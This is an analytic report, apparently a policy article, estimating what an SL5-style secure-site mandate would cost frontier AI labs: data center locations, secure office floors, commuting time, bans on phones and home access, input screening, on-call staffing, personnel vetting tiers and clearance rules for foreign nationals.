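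| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Fayetteville, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |

The towns for the last two come from *Every data center we're tracking*, an anonymous online list. The order is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, put Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Epoch expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. These sites can also run finished models, so not all of this power goes to training. But none of the five is within commuting distance of San Francisco.

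Thiergart and colleagues expect researchers to work in city offices rather than at the data centers. Encrypted links would connect the data centers to Red Zones in those offices, which must meet the same facility rules.

Under this design, a researcher in a San Francisco Red Zone would write her code on the broader closed network. At the edge of the building, her traffic would pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Her code would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could enter a Weight Enclave to run on a protected model.

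The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so being at the data center would not let a researcher work on the model any more directly. Only people who maintain the machines or handle the drives used for large transfers would have to be there.

### If the lab can't trust the link

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several approved encryptors in a row would protect the links between Weight Enclaves from a state attacker. The same uncertainty applies to an office link, which would depend on the same kind of equipment.

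Governments already send classified data over encrypted lines, which is some reason for optimism. The security manual of the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, lets agencies reduce the physical protection of network equipment when the classified traffic on it is encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter and want traffic from a Weight Enclave to travel in hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. It is unclear how this would work over 1,300 miles, since they describe the conduit elsewhere as a measure for nearby connections.

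A compromised office link would probably endanger research secrets more than weights. Copying a model would still be slow because of the cap on how fast data can leave an enclave, but someone who could read a month of code and messages might learn how the lab trains its next model. A mandate that covered only weights could therefore allow an office link more easily than one that also covered secrets.

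If the rule prohibited long-distance links, the lab could move its researchers to the data center or bring a smaller computing cluster to them. With a cluster inside a Bay Area Red Zone, researchers could run daily experiments locally and send only the final designs to the main site on encrypted drives. The lab would have to find space, power and cooling for the cluster, and some experiments would be too large for it.

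Relying on drives alone would be much slower. Suppose a researcher runs four short experiments a day, each depending on the result of the last. If a courier brought results back once a day, those four experiments would take four days.

A lab that moved its people to a data center would also have to choose which one, and the choice might soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several places have held it. OpenAI's planned site in New Mexico, which Epoch expects to be complete in 2028, would have more than twice the power Abilene has now. If researchers moved to Abilene in 2027, their most important training runs could be in another state a year later.

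### A secure floor in San Francisco

Staff would travel least if the secure site were inside the office they already use. The SL5 draft allows areas with no path to the protected network to sit beside a Red Zone, so the lab could keep ordinary floors in the same building. Researchers could go to those floors when they needed the internet.

Converting the floor would be a serious building job, with soundproofing, shielding against stray radio signals, and wired equipment throughout. Thiergart and colleagues also adopt government alarm rules, which require a response within five minutes if staff leave protected material out, or within 15 minutes if they lock it in approved containers. The lab would therefore need guards in or near the building at night.

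Other tenants would make all this harder. The draft calls for layers of protection around a Red Zone, such as controlled areas that an intruder must cross first. A lab that rents two floors of a tower has little control over the lobby or the floor above. Anthropic has leased a whole 27-story tower, so it would avoid this problem there. The draft also does not yet settle how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that serve more than one Red Zone.

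### Livermore, a secure campus in the same region

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is the best local example of a secure campus. It is about 40 miles east of San Francisco (NNSA 2005). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, projected that it would employ 10,750 people if the agency's expansion plan went ahead (NNSA 2023). That is about twice Anthropic's headcount in September 2026, so a large secure workforce in the region is possible.

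Some staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory waited up to 15 minutes at the west gate in the morning, according to NNSA's *LLNL SWEIS Summary* (2023), which reviews the laboratory's environmental effects. The agency proposed adding a northern entrance to relieve the traffic and removing some of the internal fences and turnstiles so that people could move around and collaborate more easily. An AI lab planning a campus could put its barriers at the edge, where staff would cross them only once or twice a day.

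Livermore was also short of classified offices. NNSA planned a new building of about 15,000 square feet for 40 to 50 people, or 300 to 375 square feet each. Anthropic's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has about 200 square feet per workstation. With as much room per person as the Livermore building, Anthropic's San Francisco tower would hold about 1,100 to 1,400 people instead of 2,100. This comparison uses only one planned building, but it suggests a lab may need more space for the same staff.

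The agency planned offices at Site 300, the laboratory's outlying test site, where staff who live in the Central Valley and beyond could use a desk for short periods and access classified computers. A frontier lab could open similar offices for researchers in the East Bay or Silicon Valley, but each would need its own shielding, vestibules and alarms.

Kimberly Budil, the director of the Livermore laboratory, said in early 2024 that the Bay Area's cost of living still deterred some recruits, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Post COVID, recruiting okay, retention still challenging at nuke labs, directors say* (2024). She added that the laboratory was "grappling with things like hybrid work", which is hard to arrange in some classified programs. A San Francisco AI lab already faces high housing costs, so moving to Livermore would not add that problem, though it could make employees' current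 homes less convenient for commuting.

### Los Alamos and the isolated site

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is much more isolated, a little over 30 miles by road from Santa Fe. It still hired 2,500 people in 2023, which its director, Thomas Mason, called a peak year. By 2024 he was more concerned about keeping them. New staff take time to learn the work, and he said the last thing the laboratory wanted was for people to become proficient and then leave.

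It is hard to tell how much isolation contributes to departures. Los Alamos's own workforce report (LANL 2022) describes a large spike in departures in fiscal 2018, when a new contractor took over, and a dip in fiscal 2020 and 2021, which it attributes to the pandemic. The laboratory's location was the same throughout, so these swings are little evidence of how isolation affects departures.

James Peery, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the conference that staff were leaving disproportionately after three to seven years, and he linked attrition in Albuquerque, where Sandia has its main campus, to schools, crime and health care, ExchangeMonitor reported. So an AI lab could build excellent offices beside a data center and still lose people over local conditions it doesn't control.

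These laboratories have had mixed results recruiting and keeping staff. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an audit for Congress using 2003 data, found that the contractors running them were generally effective at both. More recently, *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, by Werber, Klotz and colleagues, described difficulty recruiting and retaining staff and intense competition for scientific skills.

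An isolated AI site would probably find it harder to attract and keep staff than Los Alamos does. Very few other employers offer weapons designers the same work, and the town grew up around the laboratory. An AI researcher who didn't want to move to Abilene could look for a job at a rival in San Francisco, unless the same rule had forced the rival to move too.

### Construction cost and lead time

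Thiergart and colleagues give no building costs, so any figure for a secure office must rest on assumptions. If hardening an existing floor adds $500 per square foot and each person needs 300 square feet, the conversion would cost $150,000 per person. Spread over 13 years, the length of Anthropic's lease on its tower, that is about $11,500 a year, before interest, guards and maintenance.

A new campus would cost more because the lab would pay for the land and the whole building. The lab might also keep paying rent on city offices it no longer filled. Anthropic could try to sublet its tower, but if a mandate arrived in the second or third year of its 13-year lease, at least ten years would remain.

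Data centers provide a rough comparison for the lead time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power. Converting an office is a much smaller job, but shielding and inspection would make it slower than an ordinary refit.

Official approval could take longer than the building work. NNSA's review of Livermore took more than three years, from its announcement in August 2020 to the final version in November 2023. A review of one office should take less time, since Livermore is an entire nuclear laboratory. This kind of federal review might apply if the government built and owned the secure sites, as Nevo proposes for data centers.

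During the conversion, the lab would need somewhere else for the displaced staff to work. It could convert one floor at a time, which would reduce disruption but mean a longer wait before everyone covered by the mandate could move in.

### The added hours of travel

An OpenAI researcher who comes in for the required three days and travels 45 minutes each way commutes 4.5 hours a week. Coming in five days a week would raise that to 7.5 hours at the same office, 3 hours more than now, or to 12.5 hours at a site 75 minutes away, 8 hours more than now.

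The table compares her with two other people who have the same 45-minute trip. One already comes in every day, and the other keeps to Anthropic's 25% minimum, which averages 1.25 days a week.

| Present office time | Hours of travel now | Added by five days at the same office | Added by five days at a site 75 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 days | 4.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 25% | About 1.9 | About 5.6 | About 10.6 |

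Livermore is a reasonable example of the farther site, since a 40-mile drive takes 75 minutes at an average of 32 miles an hour. If the researcher also waited 15 minutes at the gate every morning, the time added to her week would rise from 8 hours to 9.25.

Of the 8 hours added for the three-day researcher, 5 come from the longer trip and only 3 from attending on two more days. She already does 60% of the travel that a mandate at the same office would require, but only 36% of what the farther one would require. An in-person culture therefore offsets a much smaller share of the travel if the site moves.

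Eight extra hours of travel a week add up to 368 hours over a year of 46 working weeks, or about six 60-hour weeks. Some of those hours would come from her free time and some from her research time. The lab could run buses, as many Bay Area companies have done, but she couldn't do covered work on the bus if the mandate ended off-site access.

If she could do all her covered work in three days at the farther site and spend the other two at home on public papers or other open material, she would travel 7.5 hours a week, the same as for five days at her present office. The lab would have to sort its work carefully, because an urgent problem with covered work on one of her days at home would mean another 2.5-hour round trip.

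These figures also assume that everyone lives closer to the old office. Suppose another researcher lives near Livermore and commutes an hour each way to San Francisco three days a week. If the secure site were 15 minutes from her home, her weekly commuting time would fall from 6 hours to 2.5, even if she went in five days a week. To estimate the average effect, a lab would need its employees' home addresses and office schedules.

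Travel hours understate the burden of a remote site. Suppose the three-day researcher flew to a data center one week in four, with eight hours of travel each way, and slept next to the site. She would keep her usual schedule in San Francisco the other three weeks. Her travel would average about 7.4 hours a week, only 2.9 more than now, but she would be away from home for a quarter of the year and could do covered work only during those weeks.

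### Staff in London and other cities

If staff outside the Bay Area get a secure office in their own city, their added travel depends on the same factors as in San Francisco. Otherwise, they must move, fly in regularly or give up the covered work.

London is the most important case, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have staff there. The SL5 draft lets the closed network span several distant facilities and does not limit them to the United States, but Thiergart and colleagues have not decided what screening would be equivalent for non-US citizens and international offices. A London office would also depend on a link across the Atlantic, and any doubt about long-distance connections would apply to that link at least as much as to one to Texas.

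A US mandate might also require every site to be in the United States. Google could then move its most sensitive work to California and leave other projects in London, or ask its London researchers to emigrate. Either choice would break up existing teams. OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same choice, but with fewer people to move.

Building locally could be cheaper than relocating people. At the assumed $150,000 per person, a secure office for 50 London researchers would cost $7.5 million, plus guards and maintenance. If the lab instead told them to move to San Francisco and a fifth refused, it would lose ten researchers from the covered work and still have to pay for the other 40 to move and for their secure space there.

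Building a secure office in every city would be difficult. The draft requires two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times, so a very small office might have to close whenever one was ill or on vacation. Anthropic's Seattle office has room for hundreds and could probably support a secure floor. Its smaller Cambridge office might justify a few rooms.

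## Losing home access, phones and open networks

Researchers who come to the office every weekday may still do part of their job elsewhere, such as answering messages on the train, checking experiments after dinner or looking up papers. A secure-site mandate could end most of this. They stand to lose home access, their phones during the day and, if the lab air-gaps the site, an ordinary internet connection at work.

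### A working day under three sets of rules

Suppose a researcher in an ordinary San Francisco office is running an experiment with several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Her lab could move her to a connected site, a guarded building where she leaves her phone at the door and can't log in from outside, but her computer still reaches the internet. Or it could move her to an SL5 site, which follows the draft by Thiergart and colleagues and also has an air gap.

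In the morning she wants to read a new paper. In the ordinary office or at the connected site, she can open it at her desk. At the SL5 site, she must either wait for the lab to screen a copy or go to a floor with internet access outside the Red Zone.

Before lunch, a traveling colleague calls her with a question. At either secure site, her phone is in a locker, so she finds the missed call two hours later. People in the building can still message her over the internal network. In the afternoon, she has a video call with the London office. A connected site could have a conference room with approved equipment, but the SL5 draft bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones. She could instead message London over the closed network, or hold the call on an ordinary floor and leave out protected information.

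At nine in the evening she would normally check her experiment from home and give the agents new instructions. Neither secure site lets her do this, though she can still read public papers at home.

| Step | Connected site | SL5 site | Rule responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public paper at her desk | Unchanged | Delayed | Air gap |
| Answering a call on her own phone | Delayed | Delayed | Phone ban |
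| Messaging a colleague in the building | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| Discussing covered work by video with London | Unchanged, with approved equipment | Forbidden | Ban on cameras and microphones |
| Running an ordinary experiment on site | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Air gap, if it needs new outside data |
| Checking a training run from home | Forbidden | Forbidden | End of off-site access |
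| Supervising AI agents from home | Forbidden | Forbidden | End of off-site access |

A lab can tighten its security a good deal before it ends home access. On the five-level scale that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built for research secrets, level 3 bans personal devices for AI research but still lets people work at home on a company laptop. Level 4 limits remote access to a few approved offices, so a researcher couldn't log in from home or a hotel. Level 5 bans remote work and also forbids staff to discuss protected insights outside approved secure areas, including by phone from home.

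### Working inside an SL5 site

Staff can reach the closed network only from a Red Zone, where the lab must remove or disable anything wireless. Taken literally, the SL5 draft's ban on microphones would cover even a desk telephone.

Government secure rooms are less strict about calls. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes Defense Department rooms designed for telephone calls, computing and document storage. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) covers unclassified telephones and approved uses of portable devices. If a later version of the SL5 standard allowed approved wired phones and conference equipment, staff could talk to other offices again, so this loss may be temporary.

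The coding rules are strictest inside the Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. Interactive coding is banned there, so staff can't run a short piece of code, look at the result and then decide what to write next. These rules most affect people who train or fine-tune protected models or study a model's internal workings, because the draft places all this work in the enclaves. If such a researcher made 20 small changes a day and each took 15 minutes to test and sign, she would wait five hours a day. She could reduce the wait by grouping her changes or trying them on a less sensitive model outside the enclave.

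Researchers elsewhere on the closed network have much more freedom. They can run experimental code that hasn't passed a full human review, as long as it runs on a confined machine with limited privileges. They can also send requests to a protected model without entering its enclave. Most quick, messy experimentation could therefore continue at nearly its present speed, if the computing power and data are already on that network.

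Large outputs are harder to move. If data could leave an enclave at only one megabyte per second, for example, transferring 100 gigabytes of records from a model's internal calculations would take about 28 hours. A researcher would have to analyze them inside the enclave, under its stricter coding rules, or take out only a summary.

### Bringing in papers, code and data

The SL5 draft requires the lab to screen any incoming material an AI model might take as input, including training data, prompts, code, configuration files and images. The lab must look for attacks such as poisoned training data and quarantine whatever fails. Thiergart and colleagues want stricter checks on riskier material, such as training data and infrastructure code. They let the lab choose whether people review all quarantined items or only a sample.

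The delay depends mostly on how often the screen raises a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of files and a reviewer takes a day to clear each one. A researcher who needs ten new files a day would have at least one held up on about 18% of days, or nearly once a week. If the screen wrongly flagged only 0.2%, this would happen about once every ten weeks. But a screen that raises fewer alarms may miss more attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker.

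A lab could avoid many of these delays by importing popular material in bulk. It could screen a software library once for everyone and bring in each day's new papers overnight. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends compiling a record of websites, which would help the lab choose what to copy. Researchers would then wait mainly for unusual or urgent items.

For everything else, they need a second computer with internet access. If it is on an ordinary floor, five ten-minute round trips would take 50 minutes a day. Putting it at the desk would save the walk, and government rules provide for unclassified systems inside SCIFs. The lab would have to pay for the extra machines and stop people from typing protected details into the wrong one. The SL5 Task Force would also need to decide whether to allow an internet connection inside a Red Zone.

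Some delays come from compartments rather than from the building or the air gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a data specialist who wants to know how the efficiency of a new training method depends on the data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the method into a Slack channel. At level 5, the specialist doesn't know who works on the method, so she sends her request through an administrative office. Two researchers write a summary that leaves out the method, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on removable media to a handoff point. A lab could impose this procedure in an ordinary office, so an estimate should count the delay under compartments.

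### Nights, weekends and on-call work

Suppose a researcher works 60 hours a week, ten of them at home. If a mandate requires all the work she does at home to be done on site, and she moves only half of it there, she loses five hours, about 8% of her week. She could reduce the loss by using her office hours for work that must be done on site and saving her reading for home.

On-call work is harder to rearrange because a training run can fail at any hour. If a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, every idle hour wastes $100,000. An engineer at home might log in after ten minutes and fix the fault in another 20, at a cost of $50,000. If she also had to drive 45 minutes and spend five getting through the entrance, the run would be idle for 80 minutes and the failure would cost about $133,000. With a 75-minute drive, it would cost about $183,000.

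The lab could instead keep engineers on site overnight, who would fix the same fault in 20 minutes, faster than someone at home. But under the SL5 draft's two-person rule, covering the 118 hours a week outside a 50-hour working week would take about six people. At $500,000 a year each, including benefits, they would cost $3 million a year. They would save $100,000 per failure compared with calling someone in from 45 minutes away, so the expense would be justified only if the lab had at least 30 such failures a year.

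Meta's experience training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips suggests that failures needing a person are less common than this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which only three needed significant manual work; software handled the rest. At that rate a lab would have about 20 such failures a year, perhaps 14 of them outside working hours. Calling people in would then cost $1.4 million a year more than having them on site, which is less than half the cost of the night team. Larger runs may fail more often, and one night team could watch several, so a lab with many large projects might still find the team worthwhile.

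Under the SL5 draft, an alert about a failed run couldn't leave the closed network. A guard or duty engineer could phone the person on call and ask her to come in, without describing the fault. At level 5 of the scale for research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the ban on remote logins, even when systems are down.

### What a trial of hybrid work suggests

Losing home days may do less harm to output than losing evening access. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 1,612 employees at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. For six months, one group came to the office five days a week while the other could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays. The groups did not differ significantly in performance reviews or promotions over the following two years, or in how much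 code their programmers wrote. Employees in the hybrid group resigned about a third less often.

Under a secure-site mandate, an OpenAI researcher who now comes in only when required would go from three office days to five, the same difference the trial tested. The result suggests that she would get about as much done, though she might like the job less. But the trial changed only where people worked on two weekdays, and did not take away their phones, ban evening logins or close the network. Trip.com's engineers also weren't running experiments overnight on some of the world's most expensive computers, so the trial can't show what a frontier lab would lose by ending off-site access.

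### AI agents raise the value of working from home

An agent can work all night, but it may stop early if it needs a decision. Suppose a researcher leaves ten agents running at 7 p.m., and three of them get stuck at 10 p.m. From home, she could get them running again in ten minutes. If she had to wait until 9 a.m., each would sit idle for 11 hours, and the ten agents together would lose almost a quarter of the night's work.

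She could give every agent a backup task, let it make decisions that are easy to reverse, or have another AI model supervise it. The lab could also pay someone to watch many researchers' agents overnight, though strict compartments would limit how many projects that person could see. Better agents will probably need help less often, but they may take on larger tasks, so an agent that misunderstands its instructions at 7 p.m. could waste more computing power by morning.

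The agents can keep working, since a frontier lab can run its own models inside the closed network. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues forbid coding assistants that depend on an outside company's cloud, but not local ones. Researchers would still lose access to rivals' models, which may be better at some tasks.

The speed limit on an enclave is unlikely to seriously hinder agents that mainly write text. A token is roughly four bytes, so one megabyte per second could carry about 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. A lab that wanted more could remove the model's reasoning from its replies, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest, or have the protected model write plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere on the closed network.

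Screening incoming data would delay agents more. An agent that needs a new software library at 3 a.m. may have to wait for a reviewer to arrive in the morning. The air gap causes this delay, so a connected site would avoid it. Agents would sit idle while waiting for their supervisor at either site. A connected site could later allow supervision from an approved laptop, which an SL5 site could not do without giving up its air gap.

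### How much time a phone ban takes

The best-known figures on phone bans come from surveys of government employees in general. Security Magazine's *Smartphone bans are taking a toll on the federal workforce* cites a 2016 survey by the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan. The survey put the average time lost without a smartphone at 52 minutes a day and the loss in overall productivity at 28%. These numbers are hard to reconcile, since 52 minutes is only about 11% of an eight-hour day.

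Other surveys asked about the benefit of having a device. eWeek's *Federal Agencies Lagging Behind Mobility Trends* says that federal employees who used smartphones for work reported gaining 54 minutes a day. In Mobile Work Exchange's *The 2013 Digital Dilemma Report* (2013), federal employees believed that mobile devices saved them nine hours a week, or 108 minutes per workday. Many of these people needed a phone because they worked away from their desks. In the survey eWeek covered, 82% worked outside the office for some time each month. An AI researcher who sits at a networked computer all day would probably lose less time from losing a phone.

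Some of the claims also come from companies that benefit if agencies believe them. Privoro, which makes a protective case that lets people bring phones into secure areas, argues in *Nobody likes a smartphone ban* that bans hurt productivity, morale, recruiting and even security.

Evidence from secure sites is more anecdotal. Security.World's *The Costs of Mobile Isolation in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs)* describes people collecting their phones and going outside to call, so a three-minute call from a parked car can take 20 minutes. Two such trips a day would take 200 minutes a week, or 5.6% of a 60-hour week. A lab could shorten the trip by putting phone lockers beside a room with a good signal.

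A rough low estimate could be the 50 minutes a week already assumed for the entrance and phone storage. The survey figure of 52 minutes a day gives a high estimate of a little over four hours a week. The lower half of this range seems more likely for people who work mostly at a computer, but a timed trial at a lab would be far better evidence than any of these surveys.

The US private sector already has over ten thousand secure areas, according to Fisher, who says they look much like ordinary offices apart from the locks, heavy doors and lack of personal devices. So skilled staff can do their jobs without a phone in the room, though this doesn't show how much faster they would work with one.

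### Enforcing the ban, or loosening it

A device ban also takes work to enforce. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Controlled Articles* (2025) describes a government laptop whose microphone was live inside a security area for more than a year, even though purchasing rules had required the vendor to physically disable it. An employee discovered the fault by accident, and a wider review found more laptops with the same problem. An AI lab would therefore have to buy special versions of its equipment and inspect them.

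People also forget that they have phones in their pockets and carry them inside. The Department of Energy found that its sites handled these incidents inconsistently, and in some cases staff decided whether to open an inquiry based on how long the phone had been inside. If 500 people at a lab each forgot once a year, security staff would have about two incidents every working day. A full inquiry into each one could take more of the lab's time than using the phone lockers does.

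A lab could limit the ban to its most sensitive rooms. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mobile Devices* allows staff to carry mobile devices in some restricted parts of the site but never into a SCIF or similar secure room. With such a rule, a researcher who spent half her day on an ordinary floor could answer calls and messages there.

Specially managed phones are another option. *How to Enable Secure Mobility for Fixed Location Workplaces* (2024), from ATARC, a group that promotes new technology in government, describes phones that government employees could use in secure spaces if the phones meet federal rules on shielding and surveillance. The group's *Future of Secure Work* (2024) sets a goal of continuous access to text messages, calendars and unclassified email. The SL5 draft bans all wireless devices in Red Zones, which rules out these phones there, but a less strict mandate could allow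 them.

### Caregivers and people who use medical devices

These rules would affect some people much more than others, which an average would not show. A parent, for example, may need to hear from a school within minutes. A lab could staff a desk to take urgent calls and send someone to fetch her, which would cost little if many researchers shared it. The desk would not help her with routine calls to doctors or banks, which often have to happen during business hours.

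Losing home access would be harder for her to manage. If she leaves at 4:30 p.m. to collect her children and works from 9 to 11 p.m. after they are asleep, she would lose ten hours of work over five days that she can't replace by staying late. Ten hours of childcare a week at $30 an hour would cost the lab $13,800 over 46 working weeks. That is small compared with a researcher's pay, but she would see her children less, and some parents would refuse the arrangement.

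The SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices has no medical exception, although many hearing aids, insulin pumps and glucose monitors use Bluetooth. US disability law generally requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so a lab would need a way to inspect and approve such devices. It might ask a researcher to switch off the wireless function of her hearing aids, which would usually still work without it. But some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically using readings that a separate sensor sends by Bluetooth. A researcher who relies on one would need an exception or a job outside the Red Zone.

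## Vetting, nationality and who could enter

Office attendance does not reduce the cost of vetting. Suppose a mandate required researchers to work at a secure site in San Francisco. A Chinese citizen who has worked at her desk in the city every weekday for four years would barely notice the change, while a US citizen who works from home in Denver would have to move. If the mandate also admitted only US citizens, only the Denver researcher could enter.

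A mandate would add less cost at a lab that already vets its staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting and monitors its staff for insider risks. But this description is too general to show how close the company is to what a mandate might require.

### The five SenL tiers

Thiergart and colleagues want each lab to give every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Everyone, even at SenL-1, would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for US government security clearances, which asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and debts. A lab could check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use, so it would see less than a government investigator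 does.

Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Vetting | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval rules |
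| SenL-5 | Interviews with the employee and references | Special rules for weight custodians, limits after leaving the job |

The lab would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring would also increase with each tier, from periodic criminal checks and account audits at SenL-1 to intensive monitoring of SenL-5 holders whenever they used the most restricted systems.

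The paperwork would take little time. If each rescreening took five hours, a SenL-5 holder would spend about 4.6 hours a year on it, less than 0.2% of her working time if she works 60 hours a week. If 500 people held SenL-5 and one investigator could rescreen 100 people a year, the lab would need about five investigators. At $350,000 each, they would cost $3,500 per person vetted.

The lab would also have to protect the forms, which a foreign spy could use to find people to blackmail. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

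The work of reporting foreign contacts would fall mostly on immigrants. A researcher who calls her parents in Shanghai every week would file 52 reports a year if she had to report every conversation, but could report her parents once if the rule covered only continuing relationships. The government's rules for people with clearances focus on continuing relationships, and a lab's rules would probably do the same, since its staff meet foreign researchers at every conference.

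### Who could use a terminal alone

The escort rule could cost far more than the paperwork. Every access point to the closed network has to be inside a Red Zone, where Thiergart and colleagues let only SenL-5 holders go without an escort. Anyone else, including a SenL-4 holder, must have a SenL-5 holder with them the whole time, and the lab must log everything the visitor does. Two authorized people must also be in the zone at all times.

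Read literally, this means that to use a terminal, a researcher who never handles the model weights needs either the vetting tier meant for the weights' custodians or an escort all day.

Suppose 100 researchers work on a secure floor and 20 hold SenL-5. The other 80 need escorts. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how many people one escort may watch. If an escort could watch five, the lab would need 16 escorts. At $200,000 each, they would cost $3.2 million a year, or $40,000 per escorted researcher. If each researcher needed her own escort, the cost would be $16 million a year.

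The 20 researchers with SenL-5 could each escort four colleagues for free. But whenever an escort went to lunch, those four would have to leave their terminals or find another escort. The 20 would also have to watch what their colleagues were doing, which would interrupt their own research.

The lab could avoid escorts by raising all 100 researchers to SenL-5. It would then have to interview all of them and impose the limits on what they can do after leaving. California generally voids agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, so it isn't clear how strict those limits could be. Putting everyone in the top tier would also defeat the purpose of having five tiers.

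Thiergart and colleagues probably don't intend this. They describe SenL-5 as a tier for weight custodians and want the broader closed network to support quick experiments. But if a regulator copied the March text into law, the escort rule would become law too.

### Whether the revised text changes the rule

The unofficial web copy updated in June 2026 is inconsistent about who needs vetting. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* page requires it for people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves and doesn't mention the rest of a Red Zone. Under that wording, most researchers might work on the broader network at a lower tier. But the copy's architecture overview still requires SenL-5 for unescorted entry to a Red Zone, and its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* page still substitutes SenL-5 for a government clearance.

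Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact definitions of the tiers to a separate SenL framework. Hacker News user luiscosio, apparently the draft's co-author Luis Cosio, described the framework as a way to label a lab's assets, such as weights, training data and test sets, by sensitivity. Each label determines who may use the asset and what logging and two-person rules apply. A lab could give its ordinary research code a lower label than its weights.

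That would allow more people to open the code, but it wouldn't settle who may enter the room, because everyone near a terminal may be able to see a restricted file displayed on it. A lab could solve this with separate Red Zones for different levels, but it would need more doors, alarms and walls. Until the SL5 Task Force clarifies the rule, it makes sense to estimate the cost both with and without escorts for most researchers.

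The June wording also lets labs achieve adequate vetting either by using the SenL tiers or by partnering with the government and relying on its investigators. The SL5 Task Force thinks the government route gives the strongest assurance, though it might need new legal authority.

### How long a clearance takes and who can hold one

Government vetting can be slow. In June 2018 the federal system had more than 725,000 investigations pending, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. Waits have shortened since then, but in 2024 and early 2025 a contractor's top secret clearance still took about eight months on average.

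A wait of that length would seriously disrupt a lab that is growing quickly. Anthropic's headcount more than doubled between January and the end of September 2026. If its research staff grew at the same rate, about half of them had joined since January. If each new hire had needed a clearance that took eight months, nearly half the research staff would still have been waiting for one at the end of September.

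A lab could begin vetting recruits before their first day, or start them on unprotected research. The government sometimes grants interim clearances, and the SL5 draft allows provisional access with extra controls. A lab could finish vetting existing staff before the mandate took effect, so delays would mostly come from new hires.

Citizenship is a harder barrier than the wait. Only US citizens can hold a full security clearance. Agencies can give a non-citizen with a rare skill limited access to some classified material, but not to top secret material. Dual citizens are eligible, though an investigator may ask about their other country.

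The clearance rule is stricter than export law, which doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. Permanent residents can't hold a clearance until they become citizens, and they can usually apply for citizenship after five years. People on work visas must get permanent residence first, which often takes many years for those born in India or China.

Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance either. *Recruiting and Clearing Personnel with Foreign Ties* says that nearly half of full-time graduate students in the natural sciences and engineering at US universities are foreign-born. It describes the US citizens among them as highly skilled candidates who struggle to get through the security process because of their foreign ties. A lab that hired only citizens could still lose people to a government-style review.

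A mandate could avoid requiring security clearances. Frontier models belong to private companies, and unless the government classifies the research, no one needs a clearance to see it. The government already vets many people without giving them clearances. RAND describes "public trust" positions, whose holders don't need access to classified information but could do harm through poor judgment or misconduct. A mandate based on that kind of review could set its own citizenship rule.

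### How many researchers are foreign nationals

No frontier lab publishes the nationality of its researchers, so the best evidence covers the field as a whole. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

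The 70% can include US citizens, so it is not the share who are foreign nationals. For example, a researcher who was born in Beijing, took her doctorate at Stanford and became a US citizen in 2022 counts toward it, but she could hold a clearance and is not a foreign person. A man born in Ohio who studied at Oxford also counts, because he is foreign-educated.

Just Security also cites the think tank MacroPolo's finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. This is good evidence that Chinese universities train much of the field, but it doesn't show how many people at a San Francisco lab hold a Chinese passport today. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint says only that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ "large numbers" of foreign nationals.

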